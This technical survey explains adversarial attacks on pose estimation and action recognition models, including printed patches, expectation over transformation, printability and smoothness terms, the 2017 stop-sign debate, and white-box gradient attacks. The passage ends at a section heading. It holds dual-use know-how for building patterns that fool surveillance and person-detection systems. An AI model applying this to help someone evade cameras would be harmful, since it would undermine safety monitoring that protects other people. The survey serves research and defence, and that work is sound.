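# Physical-world adversarial attacks on human pose estimation and action recognition

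## Pose estimation, action recognition and where an attacker can act

Human pose estimation locates a person's joints in an image, and action recognition identifies what a person in a video is doing. Engineers use the two, often with one feeding the other, in surveillance, gesture control, exercise coaching and fall alarms. Nearly all of these systems now use neural networks. As in other applications of neural networks, a small change to the input that is computed to cause an error, called an adversarial perturbation, can make the output badly wrong.

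Most researchers who attack pose and action models add the perturbation to an image file, which assumes the attacker can modify that file. An attacker in front of the camera can instead wear a printed shirt, hang up a pattern or switch on a lamp. This is harder, because enough of the perturbation has to survive the effects of fabric, lighting, the lens and compression to cause the same errors. Judging how often that happens requires some knowledge of the models.

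### From an image to joints

A pose estimator takes an image and returns keypoints, which are joints and a few facial landmarks. Most 2D estimators are trained on COCO, a large public collection of annotated photographs, so they return its 17 keypoints: nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Monocular and Multi-view 3D Human Pose Estimation Models* (2026), a comparison of models for analysing fitness exercises, calls this format widely used.

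Pose estimation models find a joint's coordinates in one of two ways. In direct regression, the network outputs an x and a y for every joint, as in DeepPose, which brought deep learning into the field. A heatmap model instead outputs a small image for each joint, where brighter spots are more likely locations, and the program takes the brightest spot as its answer. During training, the correct image is a blurred dot centred on the true joint (Shah, Jain and colleagues, 2019, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*).

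The difference probably matters to an attacker. With heatmaps, a predicted joint can jump from a wrist to a chair leg when a false peak becomes higher than the true one. Regression predicts coordinates without peaks, so they shift gradually as the underlying features change. *Transformers with Joint Tokens and Local-Global Attention for Efficient Human Pose Estimation* (2025) rates heatmaps as more accurate and generally more robust, but on ordinary images rather than attacked ones. Some recent models have returned to regression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) traces the field's move from regression to heatmaps and places YOLO26, a recent member of a family of fast detectors, among the models that went back.

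Pose estimators also differ in how they handle photographs of several people. A top-down estimator first runs a person detector, which draws a box around everyone it finds. It then crops each box, scales it to a fixed size and runs the joint-finding network on the result. HRNet and ViTPose, two standard and accurate models, work this way. Computation grows in proportion to the number of people (*Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, 2026). More seriously, the joint-finding network inherits every mistake the detector makes. If the detector misses someone, the estimator produces no pose for that person.

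Bottom-up estimators do not use person boxes. OpenPose, the best known of them, finds all the joints in the image at once and then groups them into bodies. To group them, it uses a second output, a field of vectors that point along the limbs and link each elbow to its own wrist. Crowds are difficult for this approach. *YOLO-Pose* (Maji, Nagori et al., 2022) shows an image in which another bottom-up model locates most of the joints correctly but assigns them to the wrong people.

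Their own model is single-stage, predicting the box and the skeleton together in one pass. For each candidate person, it outputs 51 extra numbers: an x, a y and a confidence for each of the 17 keypoints. A joint may lie outside the box, so a slightly wrong box does less harm than it would in a top-down system.

A top-down system gives an attacker two networks to break, and breaking the detector is enough. The standard method of computing a perturbation traces the error backwards from the output to the pixels, but in the system Shah and colleagues studied, the cropping and rescaling between the two networks interrupted that trace. They attacked only the detector and left the joint attack for later work. An attacker who just tries changes and observes the output avoids this problem because that approach doesn't need the trace.

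### From frames or joints to an action

Some action recognisers take video frames as input. These are typically convolutional networks whose filters span time as well as the image, or transformers adapted to video. According to *SAFER-Activities* (2026), a dataset for detecting falls, such models can use appearance, the surrounding scene and the objects in people's hands. Other recognisers take only a sequence of joints that a pose estimator has extracted. Many of these are graph networks in which each joint at each moment is a node, linked to neighbouring joints and moments.

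In *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built PoseConv3D, a different kind of joint-reading model that turns the joints back into heatmaps, stacks them over time and runs a convolutional network on the stack. Their results suggest how much the surroundings contribute to recognition. On Kinetics-400, a collection of general web videos, joints alone gave 47.7% accuracy, against 84.9% for the best frame-reading model they cite. On a gymnastics dataset, where everyone is in a gym and only the movement differs, joints did better than frames, 92.0% to 88.5%.

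A pattern on a wall might therefore fool a recogniser that reads video frames, even if nothing on the person changes. A recogniser that reads joints does not take the wall as input, but its joints come from an estimator that reads pixels, so any errors the estimator makes are passed on to the recogniser. Duan and colleagues describe skeleton sequences as immune to background and lighting changes, which is true of the recogniser by itself but not of the recogniser and estimator together.

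How much accuracy is lost to bad joint estimates depends heavily on the recogniser. Duan and colleagues deleted one randomly chosen arm or leg joint from every frame of the gymnastics videos. A graph network's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.7%, while PoseConv3D's fell from 92.4% to 91.5%. Training the graph network on damaged input brought its accuracy back to 90.6%. An attacker could reduce accuracy further than these random deletions did, because they would pick the joint and could move it somewhere misleading instead of deleting it.

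### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

Attacks on image files usually have a pixel budget, ε, which is the most any pixel may change on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 120 stays between 112 and 128, which is hard to notice when the changes look like faint noise. Shah and colleagues tried budgets from 0.25 to 32. Within its budget, an untargeted attack pushes the output away from the right answer in any direction, while a targeted attack pushes it towards a particular wrong answer, such as a pose or action the attacker has chosen.

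A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate how to change each pixel, while a black-box attacker can only query the model and see its output. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction. But papers use "black-box" in different ways. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) uses it for an attacker who queries the target repeatedly and receives only its final output, without confidence scores. Shah and colleagues use it for an attacker who computes the perturbation on a different network and hopes it transfers to the target. This second attacker needs no prior contact with the target, which is closer to the position of a stranger walking past somebody else's camera.

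Unlike an ordinary perturbation, which is fitted to one image, a universal perturbation is meant to work on many. The attacker computes it by going through a large set of training images and adding together the changes that work. Physical attacks nearly require a universal perturbation, because someone who prints a pattern on a shirt has to choose it before the camera records anything and cannot change it as they turn around.

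Faint noise also prints poorly. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of over 100 studies, notes that most physical methods therefore use a patch, a visible pattern confined to one region. These methods don't limit how much each pixel can change, but the patch is limited by its area and by how strange a pattern bystanders will tolerate.

### From the scene to the model

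On an image file the attacked input is x + δ, the original image plus the perturbation. For a physical attack Wang and colleagues write

x + R(M(δ), c)

where M stands for manufacturing the pattern, R for recording it with a camera (they call this re-sampling) and c for the conditions at the time. The plus sign is a little loose, since a printed shirt replaces the pixels of a plain one and adds nothing to them. The rest of the formula is the useful part. The model receives what is left of δ after M and R.

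An adversarial pattern computed for a shirt changes at several stages before it reaches the model. Printer inks cannot match every colour on the screen, and the cloth folds as the wearer moves. Lighting tints the pattern and casts shadows across it. The lens blurs it, more so at a distance or out of focus. The sensor gathers light over the area of each pixel and the length of the exposure, and adds noise. Compression then discards fine detail. Finally, a program resizes the frame, or cuts out and rescales a box around the person, before the model runs. Attackers can prepare for some of these losses by optimising the pattern over many simulated views, a method known as expectation over transformation.

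Physical attackers can act only at the start of this chain, by changing a surface or the light. Digital attackers act after the sensor and can alter the video file, the network stream, the decoded frames or the resized array that goes into the model. The later they act, the fewer processing steps their change goes through before it reaches the network. If the recogniser takes joints as input, an attacker can also rewrite the joint coordinates between the estimator and the recogniser. Mroczek and Kepski observe that black-box attacks on action recognition commonly do this. It needs deeper access to the system than any attack on pixels, and its only physical counterpart is to move one's body differently.

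Experiments also differ in where the perturbation enters the same chain. A digital test adds it to the image file. A digital projection uses software to draw the pattern onto a surface in real footage, following the surface as it moves and hiding the pattern when an arm passes in front. In a physical test, a camera films the pattern or light in the scene.

| Stage | Digital test | Digital projection | Physical test |
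|---|---|---|---|
| Ink and cloth | absent | absent, or imitated by software | real |
| Moving body, arms in the way | in the footage, but usually no effect on the perturbation | software makes the pattern follow them | real |
| Light on the pattern | absent | absent, or imitated by software | real |
| Lens and sensor | the pattern skips them | the pattern skips them | real |
| Compression | only if the tester compresses again | only if the tester compresses again | real, if the camera compresses |
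| Resizing and cropping | only if the tester adds the perturbation first | real | real |

Digital projection needs its own name because its results can look very much like footage of someone wearing a printed shirt. The person and the room are real, but the pattern was added digitally and never printed or filmed. Physical tests also vary in difficulty. A person standing still two metres from a known camera is an easier case than one crossing a car park.

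### What counts as success

The usual score for joints is Object Keypoint Similarity, or OKS:

OKS = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / (2s²kᵢ²)) · δ(vᵢ > 0) / Σᵢ δ(vᵢ > 0)

Here dᵢ is the distance in pixels between the predicted joint i and its reference position, s is the person's scale (the square root of the area they cover in the image) and kᵢ is a constant for that type of joint. The term δ(vᵢ > 0) is 1 if the reference includes the joint and 0 if it does not, so OKS is an average over the labelled joints, each scoring between 0 and 1. *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation* (Ronchi and Perona, 2017) explains that COCO's makers set the constants by having 5,000 images annotated several times and measuring how much the annotators disagreed about each joint. They disagreed more about hips than about eyes.

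Suppose a person covers 10,000 pixels, which gives a scale of 100, and an attack shifts one of their joints by 10 pixels. A copy of COCO's evaluation code on Hugging Face sets k to twice the value listed for each joint, which is 0.062 for a wrist, 0.107 for a hip and 0.025 for an eye.

- Wrist: k = 0.124, and exp(−100 / (2 × 12.4²)) ≈ 0.72.
- Hip: k = 0.214, and exp(−100 / (2 × 21.4²)) ≈ 0.90.
- Eye: k = 0.050, and exp(−100 / (2 × 5²)) ≈ 0.14.

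Ronchi and Perona count scores above 0.85 as good, because human annotators differ by about that much, and scores from 0.5 to 0.85 as jitter. By that standard, the same 10-pixel error leaves the hip correct, the wrist slightly off and the eye clearly wrong.

Because OKS averages over joints, it can hide a large error in one of them. If an attack moves one predicted wrist far from its correct position and leaves the other 16 joints unchanged, OKS drops only to 16/17, or 0.94, and a slight shift in every joint can lower it just as much. The score also depends on the reference, which may be a human annotation or the model's own prediction on the clean image. Mroczek and Kepski use the model's prediction to steer their attack. A drop measured against that prediction shows that the output changed, but not that it got worse. Shah and colleagues also use PCKh, a coarser score that counts a joint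 as correct if it lies within half a head's size of its true position.

Neither score is well suited to a person whom the detector has lost. Without a skeleton there are no distances to measure, and COCO's code returns an empty list for an image without detections and counts the missed person under recall. Mroczek and Kepski therefore report lost detections separately. The two failures also affect the input to an action recogniser that reads joints differently. A lost detection leaves a gap in the sequence, while misplaced joints add movement that the person did not make.

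Pose errors do not reliably lead to wrong action labels. One misplaced wrist may be enough to turn one action into another that differs only in the hand, while a large error in a few frames may not affect the label of a long clip. A recogniser that reads video frames directly can mislabel an action without using joints at all. Recognisers also make mistakes when there is no attack. Mroczek and Kepski's recogniser was right on 72% to 79% of clean videos, depending on which estimator supplied the joints, so a count of all wrong labels would blame the attack for errors on at least a fifth of the clips that occur without it. They report the fall in accuracy. Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack causes the intended error. To interpret that rate, readers need to know whether the cases include clips the model already had wrong, and whether any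 wrong label counts or only the one the attacker chose.

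## What printing, lighting and filming do to a perturbation

### The first printed test

Until 2016, researchers who attacked neural networks with adversarial images supplied those images as files. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. Their target was Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Inception v3 doesn't find joints or recognise actions, but printing and filming change a pattern in much the same ways whatever model processes the image afterwards.

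They compared three attacks that use the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's error. The fast method takes a single step and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one grey level each and recomputes the gradient every time. The least-likely-class method also takes many small steps, but towards the category to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so that the model labels a dog as an aeroplane, for example, rather than as another breed of dog.

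For each attack and each of four budgets, Kurakin and colleagues picked 102 images at random. They printed the clean and attacked versions on an office printer and photographed the sheets by hand, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to find the pictures, correct any slant and crop each one to its original size. The test was fairly mild because the cropping reversed most of the effects of distance and angle.

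To measure the damage they defined a destruction rate:

d = Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)] · C(T(Aₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(Aₖ)]

Here Xₖ is a clean image, Aₖ is its attacked version, and T stands for printing and photographing. C is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the attacked images that the model misclassified in digital form, and the numerator counts how many of those it classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

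| Attack, ε = 16 | Model correct on attacked files | Model correct on photos of attacked prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the order of the attacks, so that the one that was nearly perfect on files did worst on paper and the crudest lost almost nothing. Smaller budgets fared worse, and at ε = 2 the destruction rate for the fast method rose to 61.1%. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a test using only images on which the attack had fooled the model with high confidence. For the least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, this raised the destruction rate to 87.5%, which suggests that high confidence on a file is a poor guide to whether an attack will survive printing. The researchers attribute the increase to the way iterative attacks reach high confidence,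 by making delicate adjustments across many pixels that depend on one another and that a photograph disrupts.

The destruction rate makes attacks look slightly more robust than they are, because it counts every photograph that the model still misclassifies as a surviving attack, including those that printing alone would have caused it to misclassify. In the high-confidence set for the fast method at ε = 16, the model classified every clean image file correctly but only 81.8% of the photographs of clean images.

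### Losses between the printer and the model

Printing can introduce colour errors far larger than the perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. When they let an attack change any pixel of a face in an image file, it needed to change each pixel by only 1.7 levels on average, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel.

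Uniform dimming does fairly little harm to a perturbation because it scales the whole pattern down without changing its shape. Kurakin and colleagues tested changes in brightness and contrast in isolation by applying them in software to 1,000 attacked images. These changes undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. A shadow across half a shirt does more harm because it adds an edge, and a lamp reflected in glossy paper can hide part of the pattern completely.

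The camera then makes its own adjustments. Exposure sets how much light the sensor collects, and the camera records anything too bright as 255. Two stripes that should read 260 and 276 both come out as 255, which erases the contrast between them. White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different factors so that white objects look white under a yellowish lamp. This changes the pattern's colours relative to one another in a way the attacker cannot control. In a dim room the camera may also lengthen the exposure, which blurs anything that moves.

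Distance and viewpoint determine how many pixels the pattern covers. Its width in the image is inversely proportional to distance, so a print that is 200 pixels wide at two metres is 50 pixels wide at eight. Turning it 60 degrees away from the camera halves that width.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. JPEG compression represents small blocks of the image as mixtures of coarse and fine waves and generally rounds the fine ones most heavily. Both preserve broad shapes but remove fine detail, where a faint perturbation tends to be. In software tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur, added noise and JPEG had much higher destruction rates than changes in brightness or contrast, reaching 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks, but none undid every attack.

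Finally the program shrinks the frame to the size the model expects. An example with invented numbers shows what this can do. Take a flat grey surface and add a checkerboard in which each pixel is alternately 8 levels brighter and 8 levels darker. Halve the image by averaging every 2×2 block. Each block holds two pixels at +8 and two at −8, so the average is

(8 − 8 − 8 + 8) / 4 = 0

and the perturbation has vanished. Now take a pattern of the same strength made of broad areas, each many pixels across. Inside a bright area, all four pixels of a block are at +8 and so is their average. Even if haze and poor light have already removed 40% of the contrast, 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 levels remain after the resizing. The checkerboard would have been lost in any light.

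How broad the pattern's squares must be depends on the camera's distance. Squares that are 16 pixels wide in the image at two metres are one pixel wide at 32 metres, so the broad pattern becomes a one-pixel checkerboard.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, halved the resolution of attacked image files of stop signs, enlarged them again and passed them to an object detector. When the perturbations were fitted to single images, the detector missed all ten signs before the resizing and found all ten after it. Perturbations fitted to many frames at once were much larger and more visible. One of these hid the sign in 109 of 110 images before the resizing and in 102 after it.

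### Preparing a pattern for the camera

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, puts the losses into the calculation. An ordinary attack looks for the image x′ that makes a chosen wrong answer y* most probable. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, instead look for the x′ that maximises

E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

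Each t is one simulated way of filming the image, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness and some noise. T is the range of these that the attacker chooses to consider, and E is the average over them. The second term penalizes visible changes. In it, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original after the same simulated filming, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

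At every step, the program draws a batch of random views, works out how each pixel should change to help the attack in each view, and adjusts the pixels in the average direction. A change that helps in one view but hurts in another cancels out, so only changes that help in most views accumulate, and fine noise rarely helps in most views.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images to make Inception v3 give a chosen wrong answer, then tested each under 1,000 random simulated transformations. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed two altered objects and photographed each 100 times while moving around it. The model classified a toy turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in two. It classified a baseball as an espresso in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in ten. It made no errors on unaltered prints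 of either object.

This robustness makes the perturbation more visible. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation, so a pattern that must survive rotation, shifting and rescaling has to be stronger than one that must survive only rotation. If the range is too wide, no pattern will work.

The method also offers no guarantee for conditions outside T. For the turtle, T included every rotation, brightness from half to double and substantial errors in each colour channel, but camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 simulation units, a change of a fifth. The photographs are therefore good evidence about angle and lighting but rather weak evidence about distance. If T leaves out motion blur, the pattern may still survive it if resistance to noise and rescaling happens to favour broad shapes, but the average does not penalise patterns that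 blur would wipe out. The simulation can be crude, though. Athalye and colleagues succeeded by assuming random colour errors of a plausible size, without measuring their printer's colours.

Sharif and colleagues took the opposite approach to colour and did measure the printer. They printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to a set P of 30 colours that the printer could produce. The non-printability score of a pixel with colour q is the product of its distances to all of them:

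NPS(q) = ∏ |q − p|, over every colour p in P

A pixel's non-printability score is the product of the distances between its colour and each printable colour, so one close match brings it near zero. The pattern's score is the sum over its pixels, and the optimisation tries to keep it low. The method also uses a map from requested colours to printed colours to choose the request that would print closest to the intended colour.

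Total variation deals with detail. For a perturbation r with value r(i, j) at row i and column j, it is

TV(r) = Σ √[(r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))²]

so it adds up how much each pixel differs from the neighbours below and beside it. In the invented example above, every neighbour in the checkerboard differs by 16 levels and each pixel contributes √(16² + 16²) ≈ 22.6. In the broad pattern, a pixel contributes nothing unless it lies on a boundary. Keeping total variation low therefore steers the attack towards patterns that a camera can resolve.

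Both terms help the printed pattern look roughly as planned, but they also restrict the attacker. A smaller palette and smoother shapes leave fewer ways to mislead the model for a given amount of visible change, so the pattern must be bolder or cover more area, or it will fail more often. The printability term is also specific to the printer used and the lighting in which the palette was photographed.

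Three of the researchers wore printed frames designed with a single objective that combined printability, smoothness and a set of training photographs. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows. In half of the trials they tried only to avoid recognition, and the face recogniser misidentified them in 80% to 100% of the images. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success ranging from 16% to 100% depending on the wearer and the target. In image files, the same kind of attack had succeeded in at least 91% of attempts. One wearer could not avoid recognition by one of the models at all until the frames were enlarged from about 6% of the image to 10%, which also made them more conspicuous.

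### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks might be little more than a curiosity. A car's camera films a stop sign from many distances and angles, and they expected a perturbation to work at only a few of them. They computed perturbations against an early YOLO detector, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They allowed changes of around 50 grey levels, which favoured the attacker. Even so, the iterative attack's destruction rate, the share of perturbations that stopped working once printed and photographed, rose from 32% at the nearer distance to 86% at the farther one. When they attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, the detector misread an altered sign in only two frames.

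Their figures for 1.5 metres are shaky, because at that distance YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs. Unlike the others, a coarser perturbation that they had computed against a separate sign classifier worked better from farther away. Its destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that each perturbation has a distance at which it works best, which is more careful than claiming that distance defeats perturbations. They left open whether anyone could make one that works from most viewpoints.

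Athalye (2017) replied five days later, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, with *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for the AI company OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 classified it as a desktop computer, but the model classified it as a cat again when he enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.002, which adds 0.6 of a pixel to an image 300 pixels wide. When he optimised over many random scales, and then over rotations, shifts and noise as well, a single picture stayed misclassified under all of them. This method was an early form of EOT.

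The reply was less conclusive than it seemed, because Lu and colleagues had attacked a detector and Athalye had attacked a classifier. Evtimov and colleagues had also printed stop signs that a classifier misread in footage from a moving car. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran Evtimov's images and videos through two detectors, YOLO and the slower, more accurate Faster R-CNN. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

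Lu and colleagues attributed the result to cropping. Evtimov and colleagues had cut the sign out of each frame and resized it before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find the sign and never places its box exactly, so the pattern reaches the classifying stage slightly shifted and rescaled each time. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors were immune. They also observed that the version of Athalye's cat that still worked after both scaling and rotation looked plainly tampered with.

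Two months later, three of the four had fooled a detector themselves, in the paper that contains the resizing test. Their method resembled EOT but used real footage instead of simulated views. They filmed stop signs while approaching them and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence across the frames. Software then drew the pattern onto the signs in the footage. The detector found the sign in 1 of 110 frames with one of the milder patterns and in 1 of 40 with the most extreme, but they had used more than half of the frames in each count to compute the pattern.

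The two performed very differently once printed. The detector found the milder print in 121 of 185 frames, no worse than it did on an ordinary sign nearby (109 of 187). It found the extreme print in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign. The comparison probably understates the effect of both prints, because the ordinary sign was smaller and so easier to miss. Lu and colleagues also report that it is hard to make a detector miss a sign close to the camera, and that patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

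Later work on detectors confirmed both points. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) found the perturbations from Evtimov's group insufficient against detectors, then adapted the method to make posters and stickers that hid a stop sign from them at varying distances. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another stop-sign attack on Faster R-CNN, calls its perturbations "overt" and says people would probably notice them. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), explains that a perturbation aimed at a detector has to be large for the camera to capture it.

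Lu and colleagues were right about the perturbations that existed in July 2017, but it would be wrong to conclude from their work that no pattern could cope with a moving camera. Their argument about detectors has held up better than the claim in their title, and it applies directly to the person detector in a top-down pose estimator. Unlike stop signs, people are also neither flat nor rigid, and their shapes vary.

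### What still goes wrong

Distance and angle are the best-documented problems. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of printed patch in 540 phone photographs, taken under five light levels and at several distances and angles. Average precision, a score for how well the detector finds objects, rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, so the patches lost much of their effect. They worked best within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. The detectors had defences running, so results for undefended detectors might differ.

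Some of this is the resizing problem again. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that a patch changes scale when software fits it to a target, when preprocessing shrinks the image, and when a camera views it from another distance or angle. An attacker can simulate all of these changes, but covering a larger range of distances requires a wider T and therefore a stronger pattern. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on aerial cameras as harder than ground-level attacks, partly because the distances are longer and the changes of scale more severe.

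Printing also still changes a patch's colours. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three patches with their printed copies and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average, though this figure doesn't measure how much they changed. The paper concludes that success in software does not ensure success outside it, which is well supported. Its further conclusion that attackers must therefore optimise their patches in front of a real camera goes too far, because Athalye and colleagues optimised their turtle entirely in simulation.

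A middle course is to measure the colour error and build it into the simulation. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, photographs a printed colour board and trains a small network to predict how each digital colour will look to the camera. It reports that patches optimised without such a step generally stop working once printed. The method resembles the colour map Sharif and colleagues used ten years earlier, but corrects for the camera and lighting as well as the ink. The calibration presumably needs repeating when the lighting changes.

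Light and body shape are harder to simulate than colour or scale. *AdvReal* (2025), a study of printed clothing, argues that the random rotation, cropping and noise common in earlier simulations do not reproduce changes in lighting and pose. It adds simulated lighting and cloth folds to the optimisation. In physical tests against a recent version of YOLO, the resulting patterns succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for each of two earlier methods. The size of the gap suggests that the added realism matters, but the methods also differ in other ways, and the comparison is *AdvReal*'s own.

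Better preparation may also make a pattern look strong in tests that happen to suit it. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that EOT, smoothing and printability terms improve how attackers make a patch but do not solve how to evaluate it. Once the patch is on the wall it cannot change, but its effect varies with the camera's path, the target's pose, the distance and the surroundings. A handful of photographs covers only a few of those combinations. *AdvScene* therefore reconstructs a real scene in software and moves the camera through it step by step, keeping the patch the same, to show the distances and angles at which the patch stops working.

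## Pixel-level attacks on pose estimators

### Noise added to photographs

A perturbation that would not survive printing can still do great damage in an image file, and most research on attacking pose estimators uses files. The broadest early test is the one by Shah and colleagues, which they published in 2019 and extended in 2021. They attacked six estimators, each designed for a photograph of one person. DeepPose regresses coordinates, and the other five produce heatmaps:

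- Stacked Hourglass, in versions with two and eight stages, repeatedly shrinks and enlarges the image features, and each stage refines the heatmaps from the one before.
- Attention Hourglass adds a component that relates neighbouring parts of the image.
- DLCM also learns bones and larger body parts, so it has some model of how joints fit together.
- Chained Predictions finds the joints one at a time and uses each to help locate the next.

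The photographs came from COCO and from MPII, another public collection with annotated joints. The main results are for MPII and use PCKh, the share of joints predicted to within half a head's size of their annotated positions. Because the six models start with different accuracies, Shah and colleagues report each model's score on attacked images as a percentage of its score on clean ones.

In the main tests the attacker had white-box access. The untargeted attacks used the fast and basic iterative methods, which Kurakin and colleagues had printed in 2016. The iterative method repeats

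xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ)))

where L is the model's error against the true pose and ∇L is its gradient. The step size α was between a third and half of ε. The clip function brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

Attacks with more steps were much more effective. At ε = 8, the least affected model kept about 75% of its accuracy after one step and about 20% after ten. After a hundred steps, every model kept less than 5%. Kurakin and colleagues' rule of thumb is that ten steps at this budget are enough to defeat an image classifier, so pose estimators take more steps to break. Shah and colleagues suggest that PCKh is a lenient score and that processing the image at several scales partly protects hourglass networks.

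In the 2016 tests on a classifier, single-step perturbations survived being printed and photographed best, and iterative ones worst. If the same holds for pose estimators, printed attacks on them would be difficult, because they resist single-step perturbations better than iterative ones. Shah and colleagues did not print or film any perturbations, so their results can't show whether it does.

To test whether people could see the changes, 36 participants rated 31 pairs of original and attacked images. Based on their ratings, a randomly chosen person would notice the change in a randomly chosen image an estimated 17% of the time at ε = 4, 48% at ε = 8 and 78% at ε = 16. The attacks therefore became reliable at roughly the same budget at which people began to notice them.

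### How noise moves a joint

To move the predicted wrist in a heatmap model, the attacker has to make a false peak higher than the true one. Suppose the peak at the true wrist has a height of 0.8, and a chair leg that looks slightly like a forearm produces a peak of 0.3. The attacker then has to overcome a gap of 0.5.

For each pixel value i, the gradient gives the amount gᵢ by which the gap shrinks if that value rises by one grey level. If the attacker changes the values by δᵢ, the gap shrinks by approximately

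Σ gᵢδᵢ

An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values. Suppose every gᵢ has a size of 0.0000004, which is far too small for any one pixel to matter. The attacker changes each value by 8 levels in whichever direction shrinks the gap, so that all the contributions add up:

8 × 196,608 × 0.0000004 ≈ 0.63

This is more than 0.5, so the chair leg now has the higher peak and the predicted wrist jumps to it. The prediction does not move until the peaks cross. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because about half of its contributions widen the gap between the peaks and mostly cancel the rest. Its typical net effect is about 443 (√196,608) times smaller, or roughly 0.0014.

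Real networks are not linear, so each gᵢ changes as the image changes. Many small steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, therefore achieve more than one large step. Such noise is also fragile because its effect is a sum over nearly 200,000 tiny changes, and it works only if they keep the right sign.

Attacked heatmaps largely fit this account. When Shah and colleagues pushed a joint towards a chosen position, the heatmap often had two bumps, one at the true joint and one at the target. They also measured how far each bump departed from the ideal blurred dot, which averaged 0.00064 on clean images, 0.00090 under untargeted attack and 0.00102 under targeted attack. They considered these differences too small to detect attacks reliably. Counting the bumps might work better against targeted attacks, although a second person in the picture would also produce a second bump.

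### Heatmaps against coordinates

DeepPose and Stacked Hourglass differ in many ways besides their outputs, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of heatmaps. Shah and colleagues therefore put a regression output and a heatmap output on the same kind of network. After a ten-step attack at ε = 8, the regression version kept 6.8% of its accuracy and the heatmap version kept 17.3%. The regression version had been pretrained on ImageNet, which they found improves robustness, but this heatmap version had not. A heatmap version with the same pretraining came close to DLCM, the most robust of the six networks, which kept 21.6%.

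Two explanations have been proposed for why heatmap models withstand these attacks better than DeepPose, a regression model. The first is that a heatmap can only place joints inside the image, whereas DeepPose under attack sometimes returned anatomically impossible poses. The second is that the loss L, which the attack increases, measures different things in the two kinds of model. In a regression model, it measures how far the predicted joints are from their true positions, which is nearly what PCKh measures. A heatmap model's loss measures the difference between the predicted and target heatmaps, which can grow considerably without moving the peaks that determine the predicted joint positions.

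If the second explanation is right, part of the heatmaps' advantage comes from the attacker choosing L poorly. An attack that directly raised a false peak relative to the true one might narrow the difference. Using more steps does narrow it, since a hundred steps defeated every model. The finding that heatmaps resist better holds for the attacks in this test, but relying on heatmaps as a defence would be a mistake.

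Among the heatmap models, DLCM may have done best because it has learned which arrangements of joints are plausible. Chained Predictions did worst, presumably because its error on one joint carries over to the joints it predicts later. Adding stages helped a little. Stacked Hourglass kept 15.6% of its accuracy with two stages and 18.5% with eight.

### Chosen poses and vulnerable joints

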